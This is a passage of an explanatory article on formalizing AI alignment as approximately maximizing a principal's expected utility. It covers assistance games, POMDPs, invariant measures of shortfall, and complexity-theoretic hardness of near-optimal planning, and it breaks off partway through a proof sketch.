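# Inapproximability and the standard of approximately maximizing a principal's expected utility

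## What does it mean to approximately maximize a principal's expected utility?

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to act as the people they serve would want. The person or group an AI agent serves is its principal, a term from economics, where a principal, such as an employer, has an agent act on its behalf. Decision theory offers a way to make the aim of alignment exact. Each possible outcome is assigned a number, its utility, which is higher the more the principal prefers that outcome. The expected utility of a way of behaving is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the agent gives that outcome if it behaves that way. On one proposed definition, an agent is aligned if it behaves in a way that maximizes this expected utility.

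In symbols, let a policy π be a rule that gives the agent's action for each observation, or for each history of observations. Let x stand for a complete course of events, θ for the facts about the principal's wishes that the agent does not know, U for the principal's utility and P for the agent's probabilities. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = Σ P(x, θ | π) · U(x; θ),

where the sum runs over every combination of x and θ. The optimal value, OPT for short, is the highest value that any policy reaches, and the standard is V(π) = OPT. The utility in this formula is the principal's but the probabilities are the agent's own, so an agent with poor information can meet the standard and still fetch the wrong thing.

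Much later work builds on the formal definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a human, also called the principal, and a robot. Both act at each step and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Chance fixes θ at the start, and only the human sees it. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of rewards. There is no separate reward for the robot's learning or the human's teaching; they do these things when doing so raises the shared reward. Researchers now call such games assistance games, and the definition has changed little. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) both define the goal as the highest expected discounted reward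 for human and robot together.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a looser definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he counts an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise".

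Like Christiano's definition, the expected-utility standard does not count an agent's lack of knowledge against it, since it uses the agent's own probabilities. The two differ on limited ability. An agent that tries hard to find the best policy, but settles on a worse one because the search would take too long, is aligned by Christiano's definition but does not satisfy V(π) = OPT. Requiring only approximate maximization allows such a shortfall, up to a numerical limit.

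### A robot that can ask or act

For example, a household robot is shopping for its owner, who wants either apples or oranges. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to apples. The owner gets a utility of 10 from the right fruit and 0 from the wrong one. The robot can ask her which she wants before it leaves, but a question annoys her, which lowers her utility by 1. She is also often distracted, and names the fruit she wants nine times in ten.

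If the robot shops without asking, it should buy apples, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Oranges would bring 4, and a coin toss 5. If it asks once and buys the fruit named in the answer, it gets the right fruit with probability 0.9. Asking reduces utility by 1, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. A second question would lower expected utility. After the answer "apples", the robot's probability for apples is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, so even certainty would add only 0.7, less than the 1 lost by asking. After "oranges", its probability for oranges is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. One more answer would raise the expected payoff from 8.6 to 9.0, which is also less than the 1 lost. Two more questions would subtract 2, while even certainty would add only 1.4. So OPT is 8, and the optimal policy is to ask once and buy the fruit named. A robot that follows this policy meets the standard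 even on the one trip in ten when it brings home the wrong fruit.

Christiano thinks an aligned AI should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters (10 here), how sure it is already (0.6) and how annoying the question would be (1). If the annoyance were above 3 per question, the robot should buy apples without asking.

This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which the agent sees only signals of the true state. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) defines a POMDP as having finite sets of states, actions and observations, a starting state, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The observation function gives what the agent sees in each state, and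 the reward function gives the payoff of each action in each state. In the fruit problem, the hidden part of the state is what the owner wants, and her answer is the observation. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the states, which it updates by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

Policies differ in how much information they use. A stationary policy uses only the latest observation, a time-dependent policy also uses the current time step, and a history-dependent policy uses everything the agent has observed so far. Each type has its own optimal value, because the best policy that uses less information may achieve lower expected utility.

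### Assistance games as POMDPs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any two-player assistance game can be turned into a single-player POMDP without losing value. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see. At each step the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human, which lists an action for each possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for her true θ. The coordinator knows the rule, so it can learn about θ from her action. The POMDP has one hidden state for each pair of a world state and a possible θ.

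It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the history can be discarded once the belief is updated. The result also shows that assistance games are much easier to solve than general problems with two partly informed players, for which the known methods take doubly exponential time. The drawback is that the coordinator has many actions to choose from. If the human has 3 actions and θ has 20 possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later removed an exponential factor from the computation without losing optimality, by using the fact that the human knows θ as well as everything the robot knows.

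Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human to follow the coordinator. A more modest approach is to take the human's policy as given and find the robot's best response. This problem is also a POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call an assistance POMDP, crediting the equivalence to earlier work by Rohin Shah and others. The fruit problem is one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that what the robot learns from the human's action then depends on the human's entire policy. For example, the answer "apples" is strong evidence if the owner is right nine times in ten, but no evidence if the owner says "apples" to every question.

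### From exact to approximate

Few people expect a real agent to maximize exactly. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that expected-utility maximization is beyond the computing power of humans and machines in many decisions, perhaps most. A shopper who chooses from 10 goods has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible baskets to rank, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 different items. Bossaerts and colleagues also reject the reply that a decision-maker need only choose as if it maximized, by whatever means. They argue that anyone whose choices always match the solution to a problem has solved it, so the problem cannot be intractable.

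The usual weaker requirement is a policy whose value is close to optimal, and closeness can be defined in two ways. An additive ε-approximation guarantees that V(π) ≥ OPT − ε. A multiplicative ε-approximation guarantees that V(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × OPT, where 0 ≤ ε < 1. In the fruit problem, an additive guarantee with ε = 1 requires a value of at least 7, which the robot can reach only by asking. A multiplicative guarantee with ε = 0.25 requires at least 6, which the robot can reach by buying apples without asking. Both guarantees also depend on the scale used for utility, since preferences alone determine neither its zero nor its unit.

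### What counts as hard

To show that a problem is hard, we need evidence that no fast method solves it, and complexity theory studies that kind of evidence. The number of possible baskets in a supermarket doesn't prove that shopping is hard, because a road network also contains an astronomical number of routes between two towns, and navigation software finds the shortest in moments.

Complexity theory measures running time against n, the size of the problem's description. An algorithm is efficient, or runs in "polynomial time", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for n³ steps and about forty trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

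The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. One example is whether some ten chores on a long list would satisfy ninety of an owner's hundred wishes. The answer may be hard to find, but anyone who proposes ten chores that work can quickly show that they do. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning under uncertainty often leads to such questions, for example whether there is a first move that allows a good second move after most of the possible responses, and so on to the end. A proof of "yes" may have to cover every sequence of responses, and there are exponentially many. Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists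 believe that P is smaller than the other two classes, but nobody has proved that it is smaller than either.

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, and PSPACE-hard if the same holds for PSPACE. Researchers prove this with a reduction, an efficient translation of a known hard problem into the new one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives a short reduction for games that last a single step. It starts from the maximum coverage problem, where the goal is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible.

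The game takes place in a house with k buttons on the wall. Each element is a wish the owner may have, all equally likely, and each set is a chore that satisfies the wishes in it. The owner presses a button, and the robot, which sees the button but not the wish, does one chore. Both score 1 if the chore satisfies the wish and 0 otherwise. A policy for the robot assigns a chore to each button, so the optimal value of the game is the largest share of wishes that k chores can cover. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best coverage. It is therefore just as hard to guarantee more than that fraction of the optimal value in these games, even though the owner and robot have the same objective.

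Feige's theorem already concerns near-optimal solutions. Deriving such a theorem from a yes-or-no question requires a gap reduction, which translates the question into an optimization problem where OPT is high if the answer is yes and far lower if it is no. Even a rough approximation of OPT is then enough to determine the answer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce assistance games to POMDPs, so any method for solving POMDPs also solves assistance games. This leaves open whether assistance games are hard, since a powerful method can also solve easy problems. Showing that they are hard requires a reduction in the other direction, from a hard problem to an assistance game, as in the buttons example.

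Hardness in this sense also describes the worst case. Lusena and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm has a multiplicative guarantee for POMDPs in general, unless P equals NP or PSPACE (depending on the type of policy). They add that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated human working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, the human placed or broke 158 and the pair finished 80%. The assistant helped, but the experiment doesn't bound how much better the best policy would have done.

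### Finding a policy and computing a value

"Approximation" can mean finding a policy whose value is close to OPT or computing a number close to OPT, and Lusena and colleagues distinguish the two. Anyone who can find such a policy and compute its value can also compute such a number, so a proof that even computing the number is infeasible is the stronger result.

A history-dependent policy can be too large to write down. If there are two possible observations at each step, a table that lists an action for every history of up to 30 observations has more than two billion entries. An efficient algorithm cannot print such a table, let alone find the best one, so Lusena and colleagues state their theorem about these policies in terms of the best policy's expected utility rather than the policy itself.

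While working, an agent needs only its next action, given what it has seen, rather than the full table. With exact values, it could compute the utility it can still expect after each available action and take the action with the highest value. Approximate values may not be enough to identify the best action. For example, if a method returns values between 75% and 100% of the true ones, in the fruit problem it may report 6 for asking, whose true value is 8, and 6 for buying apples at once. The robot then has no reason to ask.

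### Two tests for a criterion

There are many ways to relax V(π) = OPT, but a relaxed criterion is useful as a standard for AI agents only if it is achievable and nontrivial. A criterion is achievable if some efficient agent can meet it on every problem in a stated class. It is nontrivial if the baseline fails to meet it. The baseline is the value of a policy that needs no intelligence, such as choosing at random or doing nothing.

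It is easy to make a standard achievable or nontrivial if it doesn't have to be both. "Do at least as well as a coin toss" is achievable, because an agent can toss a coin. Exact maximization is nontrivial, because a coin toss earns 5 in the fruit problem and OPT is 8. Increasing ε moves the standard from exact maximization toward the coin-toss standard, which makes it easier for an efficient agent to meet, but also easier for a coin toss. In the multiplicative form, a coin toss meets the standard in the fruit problem once ε reaches 0.375.

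Whether a criterion passes both tests also depends on the class of problems. For one-step assistance games that the same pair plays repeatedly, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. In a house with a hundred wishes, a hundred buttons and a separate chore for each wish, a robot that picks chores at random satisfies one wish in a hundred, while the best pair of policies satisfies them all, so 63% of the optimum is far above the baseline. A multiplicative criterion therefore passes both tests on this class, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms. But the class is narrow, because no round affects the state of the next, the owner's wishes may not change in response to what the players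 do, and the human has to run one of the two algorithms.

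## Can distance from the optimum be measured when utility has no fixed zero or unit?

In the fruit problem, a coin toss meets the multiplicative standard at ε = 0.375 only because the wrong fruit has a utility of 0 and the right fruit has a utility of 10, and the owner's preferences don't determine either number.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices between lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if to maximize the expected value of some utility function. The choices determine this function only up to a positive affine transformation. If U represents a person's preferences, then so does aU + b, for any positive a and any b. Replacing U with aU + b changes each policy's expected utility from V to aV + b, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

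The choices do determine how differences in utility compare. The owner in the fruit problem gets 9 from the right fruit after one question, so she is indifferent between that and a gamble, with no questions, that gives her the right fruit nine times in ten and the wrong fruit otherwise. If the wrong fruit has a utility of 990 and the right one 1,000, then the right fruit after one question has a utility of 999, and she is still indifferent. A measure of distance from the optimum is invariant if it gives the same result on every scale that represents the same choices. Without invariance, whoever writes down the utilities can change whether an agent meets the standard by choosing a different scale.

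### Ratios depend on the zero

Suppose the owner tells the robot which fruit she wants, without error or annoyance. OPT is then 10 and a coin toss is still worth 5, a ratio of 0.5. If we add 990 to every utility, the coin toss is worth 995 out of 1,000, a ratio of 0.995. It now meets a multiplicative guarantee with ε = 0.01, though no preference has changed. If we subtract 5 from the original utilities, the coin toss is worth 0 out of 5 and fails the guarantee for every ε below 1.

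Adding a large enough constant to the utility function brings any policy's ratio to OPT as close to 1 as one likes. But if a policy is even slightly worse than optimal, setting zero between its value and OPT makes its value negative and OPT positive, so only an optimal policy meets a multiplicative guarantee on every scale.

Ratios also fail when OPT is zero or negative. If OPT is −10 and ε is 0.5, the guarantee requires a value of at least −5, which no policy can reach. If OPT is 0, the guarantee requires exact optimality whatever ε is. Lusena and colleagues therefore note that their definition requires a non-negative optimal value, and they concentrate on POMDPs without negative rewards. With negative rewards, an algorithm with a multiplicative guarantee must find a policy of positive value whenever one exists, so it also determines whether OPT is above 0.

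This is an old complaint in the theory of approximation algorithms. Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, discuss two graph problems that we can describe with a dinner party. A host has a list of 100 people, some of whom have quarrelled, and cannot invite both members of a quarrelling pair. Inviting as many people as possible is the same task as excluding as few as possible, since the number invited is 100 minus the number excluded. One efficient method is to cross out both members of a quarrelling pair and repeat until no such pair is left on the list. Any solution must exclude at least one member of each of these pairs, so the method never excludes more than twice as many people as necessary. But it may cross out everyone, even when 50 people could have come. The host is then within a factor of 2 of the optimum in exclusions but has achieved 0% of the optimum in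 invitations. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm guarantees any fixed fraction of the largest possible number of invitations.

### Additive errors depend on the unit

An additive guarantee depends on the unit of utility but not on its zero, because adding a constant to every utility leaves OPT − V unchanged. With ε fixed at 1, the guarantee in the original fruit problem requires an expected utility of at least 7 when OPT is 8. If we divide every utility by 10, OPT is 0.8 and the guarantee requires only −0.2, so a robot that always buys oranges meets it. If we multiply every utility by 1,000, OPT is 8,000 and the guarantee requires 7,999.

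Lusena and colleagues base a theorem on this. Suppose that some efficient algorithm, given any POMDP with non-negative rewards, returns a number between OPT − k and OPT, where k is fixed. They prove that one can then efficiently determine whether any policy has a value above 0. The proof uses two facts:

- Multiplying every reward by a factor c multiplies OPT by c.
- If OPT is not 0, it is at least some positive number δ that is easy to compute. Since no reward is negative, OPT can be positive only if some policy has a chance of collecting a positive reward. Over h steps that chance is at least pʰ, where p is the smallest nonzero transition probability. So δ can be pʰ times the smallest nonzero reward, with a further reduction if later rewards count for less.

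Now choose c greater than k/δ, multiply all the rewards by c, and run the algorithm. If OPT was 0, it is still 0, and the algorithm cannot return a positive number. If OPT was at least δ, it is now at least cδ, and the algorithm returns at least cδ − k, which is positive. The sign of the result therefore shows whether OPT was 0 or at least δ. The factor c can be very large, but it is short to write down. With p = 1/2, 30 steps, a smallest reward of 1 and k = 5, c is about 5.4 billion, which has ten digits.

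As a corollary, multiplying the utilities by a large enough constant c turns the fixed additive error k into a multiplicative error as small as one likes. If c is greater than k/(εδ), then k is less than ε times the scaled optimum, so dividing the algorithm's result by c gives a number between (1 − ε) × OPT and OPT. In the fruit problem, for example, an algorithm whose error can be as large as 5 may return anything from 3 to 8. If we first multiply the utilities by 1,000, it returns at least 7,995, and dividing by 1,000 gives at least 7.995.

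An efficient method that can reach any ε above 0 is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme. Lusena and colleagues also prove the converse, that such a scheme yields a fixed additive guarantee. Running it with ε = 0.5 gives a number v that is at least half of OPT. Running it again with ε below k/(2v) gives an error of less than k. For this converse, the scheme must stay fast when ε is tiny, because a large OPT requires a very small ε.

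So if there is some multiplicative error ε that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee, they cannot guarantee any fixed additive error either, whether it is a millionth or a million.

The theorem covers total rewards over a finite number of steps and discounted rewards, for POMDPs written out as full tables. Its most important assumption is that the class of problems has no fixed upper bound on rewards. If the reward is the probability of reaching a goal, for instance, it cannot exceed 1, so multiplying it by 1,000 produces a problem outside the class. For rewards of this kind, Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko: an efficient algorithm can come within an additive constant of the optimum when the number of states that look alike to the agent is also limited. The rescaling argument therefore does not rule out additive guarantees on a fixed scale, such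 as 0 to 1, but someone has to decide which outcomes lie at 0 and 1.

### Measuring against the worst policy

No formula that uses only V and OPT can measure how far a policy is from optimal if the result must stay the same when utilities are rescaled and shifted. Demange and Paschos (1996) proved in *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial approximation theory* that a ratio of two variables cannot respect affine equivalence. For example, if a policy is worth 5 when OPT is 10, multiplying all utilities by 0.002 and adding 9.98 leaves OPT at 10 but makes the policy worth 9.99. An invariant measure would therefore have to treat 5 out of 10 and 9.99 out of 10 as equally far from optimal. The same calculation works for any two values below OPT, so the measure could only distinguish optimal policies from all others.

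A third number is needed, and one candidate is W, the value of the worst policy. The range-normalized shortfall is

(OPT − V) / (OPT − W).

A constant added to every utility cancels in each difference, and a positive multiplier cancels in the division. The shortfall is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Researchers often use 1 minus this shortfall, called the differential ratio, which Ausiello and Paschos trace to 1977. Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, asked what properties a measure should have. Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo, in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, list three from his paper: the measure should be smaller for better solutions, zero for optimal ones, and the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent problems. The ordinary ratio lacks the last property.

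Demange and Paschos (1999), in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, describe an algorithm with a differential ratio of 1 − ε as like the most intelligent algorithm to the extent 1 − ε and like the most stupid one to the extent ε. This is literally true for expected utility, because a policy with a shortfall of ε has the same expected utility as a lottery that runs the best policy with probability 1 − ε and the worst with probability ε. We can therefore state the guarantee without utility numbers by saying that the principal likes the agent's policy at least as much as that lottery.

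Near-optimality can still be hard to guarantee under range normalization. When no policy has a negative value, a range-normalized guarantee implies a multiplicative one with the same ε, so any proof that the multiplicative guarantee is infeasible also applies to the range-normalized one. *z-Approximations* (Hassin and Khuller, 2001) gives efficient algorithms with a range-normalized shortfall of at most 1/3 for the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It also shows that an efficient algorithm that achieves every ε above 0 would imply that P equals NP.

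The measure can also give poor solutions high scores. Suppose a university has 360 exams to schedule and cannot put two exams in the same time slot if a student takes both. This is the graph-colouring problem, for which Ausiello and Paschos report an efficient algorithm with a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.8. The worst schedule gives every exam its own slot. If the best schedule needs 10 slots, this ratio allows one with 79. The university would have no use for a schedule almost eight times as long as necessary, but it scores well because it is much shorter than the 360-slot schedule.

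For an AI agent, W depends on what the agent is able to do. If the robot in the fruit problem can ask at most one question, its worst policy is to ask and then buy the fruit the owner didn't name, which is worth 0. A coin toss then has a shortfall of 3/8. If the robot can ask up to 1,000 questions, its worst policy is worth about −1,000, and the shortfall of a coin toss drops to about 0.003, although neither the coin toss nor the best policy has changed.

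Catastrophes have a larger effect. Suppose a robot could burn down the house, with a utility of −1,000,000, and everything else it could do has a utility between 0 and 100. A robot that does nothing all day, for a utility of 0, falls short of the optimum by 100, which is about 0.0001 of the full range of 1,000,100. Every act except burning down the house is at least that close to optimal. The owner is indifferent between this idle robot and one that works perfectly but has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down the house.

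People who buy a household robot want to know whether it does any housework, and the measure doesn't show this, even if a wasted day is trivial compared with a fire. Choosing a smaller ε doesn't fix this in general, because the guarantee for an agent's ordinary work gets weaker as the harm the agent could do increases. With ε = 0.000001, the robot may fall short by about 1 unit in this house, but by only 0.0001 in a house where it has no way to start a fire.

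### Measuring against a baseline

The other natural choice for the third number is the baseline, B. The baseline-normalized score is

(V − B) / (OPT − B).

The score is 1 for an optimal policy, 0 for the baseline and negative for anything worse than the baseline. It is invariant for the same reason as the range-normalized shortfall. When the baseline has utility 0, the score equals the ordinary ratio V/OPT, so requiring a score of at least 1 − ε is a multiplicative guarantee with the baseline as the agreed zero.

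The table applies each measure to the robot that buys apples without asking. The worst policy is worth 0 because the robot can ask at most once. The baseline is a coin toss. The last row gives 1 minus the baseline-normalized score.

| Measure of shortfall | Original utilities | After adding 990 | After multiplying by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 200 |
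| Range-normalized | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Baseline-normalized | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

*How Far From a Worst Solution a Random Solution of a kCSP Instance Can Be?* (Culus and Toulouse, 2018) calls this score the gain ratio when the baseline is the average value of a random solution, and credits the idea to Håstad and Venkatesh. The paper studies how far that average lies from the worst value, which also tells us how much it matters whether we measure from W or from B.

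The position of the random average between the worst and best outcomes varies a great deal from problem to problem. Suppose 100 people choose between two rooms, and each of the 4,950 possible pairs wants to be together. Putting everyone in one room satisfies all the pairs. Random choices satisfy 2,475 on average, and the worst arrangement, 50 people in each room, satisfies 2,450. Random choice is therefore 1% of the way from worst to best, and the two measures nearly agree. In other problems the random average is exactly halfway. This happens when every constraint requires the number of yeses among three yes-or-no variables to be odd, or requires it to be even, because reversing all the answers breaks every constraint that held and satisfies every one that didn't. A solution 60% of the way from worst to best then has a gain ratio of only 0.2.

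In the example of the house that the robot could burn down, measuring from the value of doing nothing removes the distortion. Ordinary acts score from 0 to 1, and arson scores −10,000. The average value of a random action would be a worse baseline. If one random action in a hundred starts a fire, that baseline is about −100, and an idle robot is again within about 1% of optimal. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline if the robot's job is to keep the furnace running in winter, because the pipes may freeze.

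Choosing a baseline thus assumes something about what the principal would have without the agent's intelligence. It also determines how much a small loss lowers the score. Suppose a question annoys the owner by 2.9 instead of 1, so that asking is worth 6.1 and buying apples without asking is worth 6. A robot that buys apples without asking loses 0.1 whatever the baseline, but it scores 0.91 if the baseline is a coin toss and 0 if the baseline is buying the likelier fruit. When OPT equals B, the score is undefined. Whether an efficient agent can always score above 0 is a separate question.

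### Letting the principal set the scale

The principal could instead say how large a loss is tolerable by naming outcomes. Let a and b be two outcomes, with a better than b, and let p be a probability. The guarantee is

V ≥ OPT − p × (U(a) − U(b)).

A change of zero or unit affects both sides of this guarantee in the same way, so the guarantee is invariant even though it is additive in form. The owner in the fruit problem might accept any loss up to the annoyance of one question. That annoyance is 1 on the original scale and 1,000 if we multiply the utilities by 1,000, and the robot has to ask on either scale.

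Stating the tolerance as a risk works better than range normalization in the fire example. If the owner tolerates a loss equivalent to a one-in-a-million chance of fire, the robot may fall short by about 1 unit out of 100. The same tolerance applies in a house where the robot cannot start a fire, because the fire serves only as a unit of measurement. Money can also serve as the unit, though the owner should say how much she already has, since five dollars may matter more to her when she is poor.

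A common unit also helps when the agent doesn't know what the principal wants. The choices the owner would make if she wanted apples determine her utilities in that case up to a zero and a unit, and the same is true if she wanted oranges, but we can't tell from these choices how the two units compare. If we double the utilities for the case where she wants oranges, buying oranges without asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is more than the 6 from buying apples. So the unit can affect which policy is optimal, as well as how far the others fall short. If we knew that the right fruit was worth two dollars to her in either case, we could compare the units.

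Naming outcomes doesn't escape the theorem of Lusena and colleagues if the stakes are unlimited. Suppose an efficient agent could guarantee a loss of at most five dollars in every problem, whatever the stakes. It could then treat a fifty-dollar shopping trip as if it were a fifty-thousand-dollar one, and guarantee a loss of at most half a cent on the actual trip. To block this argument, the principal has to limit the stakes as well as state the tolerance, for example by applying the five-dollar tolerance only to trips worth at most fifty dollars.

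## How hard is it to find a near-optimal plan when the world is only partly observed?

A limit on the stakes blocks the rescaling argument, but an efficient agent may still be unable to come close to OPT. The table lists Lusena and colleagues' hardness results for tasks with a finite number of steps. Each row holds for every ε with 0 ≤ ε < 1.

| What the agent can use | What no efficient algorithm can guarantee | Unless |
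|---|---|---|
| The latest observation (stationary policy) | A policy worth at least (1 − ε) times the best stationary policy | P = NP |
| The latest observation and the time (time-dependent policy) | A policy worth at least (1 − ε) times the best time-dependent policy, even if the agent observes nothing | P = NP |
| Everything observed so far (history-dependent policy) | A number between (1 − ε) × OPT and OPT | P = PSPACE |

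An efficient algorithm can find the best stationary or time-dependent policy exactly if P equals NP, but otherwise no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a millionth of that policy's value. Choosing a larger ε therefore doesn't make the worst case any easier. In one-step assistance games, by contrast, efficient algorithms can approach about 63% of the optimum.

### Exact planning

The theorems build on an older result about exact planning. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) restates the question behind the proof in terms of actions that are forbidden in certain states. The question is whether any policy is sure to avoid them all for a given number of steps. For instance, a robot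 crossing a dark house must not roll forward at the top of the stairs, but it can't see where it is.

This question is hard because it can encode a long game. A player and an opponent take turns setting p yes-or-no variables, and the player wants the final values to make a formula true. In the POMDP, coin tosses replace the opponent. A player with no sure way to win will lose on at least one sequence of tosses, but there are 2^(p/2) sequences, so the loss may be extremely rare. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that in this kind of construction, if the answer is no, every policy misses the target payoff by at least (1/2)^(p/2), which is about a billionth with 60 variables.

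The 1987 proof therefore rules out efficient methods with extremely small errors, but few owners would mind losing a billionth of the available utility. Ruling out rougher guarantees requires a gap reduction, in which the optimal values for "yes" and "no" instances are far apart.

### Agents without memory

For stationary policies, Lusena and colleagues start from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three conditions with "or", such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The question is whether some choice of truth values for the variables makes every clause true.

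We can picture the POMDP as a row of rooms with levers. Each room has three levers, and any one of them opens the door to the next room if the robot moves it the right way, up or down. The robot tries the levers in a fixed order. If all three fail, the robot is stuck for good. Every lever has a colour, which is all the robot sees. The right way to move a red lever may be up in one room and down in another.

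Rooms stand for clauses, colours for variables, and up and down for true and false. The POMDP has one state for each lever, plus one for success and one for failure. A stationary policy picks an action for each observation, and the robot can't tell one red lever from another, so it must move them all the same way. Its policy is therefore a choice of up or down for each colour, and it gets through all the rooms exactly when the corresponding truth values satisfy the formula.

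Suppose an efficient algorithm guarantees a policy worth at least (1 − ε) times the best one, with ε = 0.9. Let the robot receive 1 if it gets stuck and 20 if it gets through. Nothing in the rooms is random, so every policy is worth exactly 1 or 20. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy is worth 20, so the algorithm must return a policy worth at least 2. That policy must therefore be worth 20, and its choices for the colours satisfy the formula. If the formula isn't satisfiable, every policy is worth 1. Following the returned policy through the rooms once therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. With 50 colours and a satisfiable formula, the algorithm would find a satisfying policy without searching through all of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible policies.

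For other values of ε, the argument is the same except that the reward for success is 2/(1 − ε), rounded up. For a guarantee of one millionth of the optimum, the reward is two million.

The problem in this construction is hard only because the robot has no memory. A robot that counted its steps would always know which lever it was facing, and could open every door with the first lever it tried. Lusena and colleagues note that their hardness results for stationary policies also apply to agents with an amount of memory fixed in advance. Showing that the problem is hard for an agent that can track time and keep a record of its history requires a different proof.

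### Agents that see nothing

Suppose a robot prepares a house for a guest by setting n switches, one at each step. The guest will have one of m equally likely wishes. Each wish lists three switch settings, any one of which satisfies the guest. The robot never learns anything about which wish the guest has.

Here the wishes are the clauses and the switches are the variables. If some combination of settings satisfies all m wishes, the robot can be certain of pleasing the guest. Otherwise, every combination leaves at least one wish unsatisfied, so the robot succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m. This time, the robot has to be consistent because it sets each switch only once, without knowing which wish it is trying to satisfy.

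With 100 wishes, the optimal value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and may be as high as 0.99 if it isn't, so a guarantee with ε = 0.1 doesn't separate the two cases. Lusena and colleagues widen the gap by chaining together m² copies of the problem, as if m² guests came one after another, each with a freshly drawn wish. The robot receives a reward of 1 if every guest leaves satisfied and 0 otherwise, and it gets no feedback until the end.

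If the formula is satisfiable, the robot can use the same good settings for every guest, and OPT is still 1. If it isn't, the robot's chance of success is at most 1 − 1/m with each guest, whatever settings it chooses. Its chance of satisfying them all is at most

(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m).

With 100 wishes there are 10,000 guests, and the chance is below 10⁻⁴³. A guarantee of any fixed fraction of OPT separates the two cases once m is large enough. For a guarantee of one millionth of the optimum, 14 wishes are enough, and one can check smaller formulas directly. The chain is long but not exponentially long. With 100 wishes and 30 switches, the task takes 310,000 steps, because each guest requires one step to draw the wish and 30 to set the switches.

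Extra memory doesn't help the robot, because it observes the same thing at every step and its history contains only the number of steps so far. The best history-dependent policy is therefore no better than the best time-dependent one. This means the proof also applies to agents with perfect memory, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee them a fixed fraction of the optimum unless P equals NP.

We can easily tell that OPT is above 0 in this problem, because a robot that sets the switches at random has some chance of satisfying every guest. Lusena and colleagues note that for time-dependent policies, approximating the optimum is harder than determining whether it is positive, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different are in fact equal. For stationary policies, even deciding whether any policy has a positive value is NP-hard.

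### Agents that remember everything

When an agent has both perfect memory and useful observations, approximating OPT is PSPACE-hard. The proof uses stochastic satisfiability, a game in which the variables of a formula are set alternately by a player and by coin flips, and the player wins if the formula is true. Adi Shamir's 1992 work on interactive proofs gives, for any constant c, an efficient translation of every question in PSPACE into such a game, with a gap in the player's chance of winning between the yes and no cases. Some strategy wins with probability above 1 − 2^(−c) if the answer is yes, while every strategy wins with probability below 2^(−c) if the answer is no.

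The next task is to turn the game into a POMDP of reasonable size. The POMDP must list all its states, so it can't have a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ ways to set n variables. Lusena and colleagues leave it to the agent to remember the values, and add a spot check to catch an agent that misreports them. Each round has three stages:

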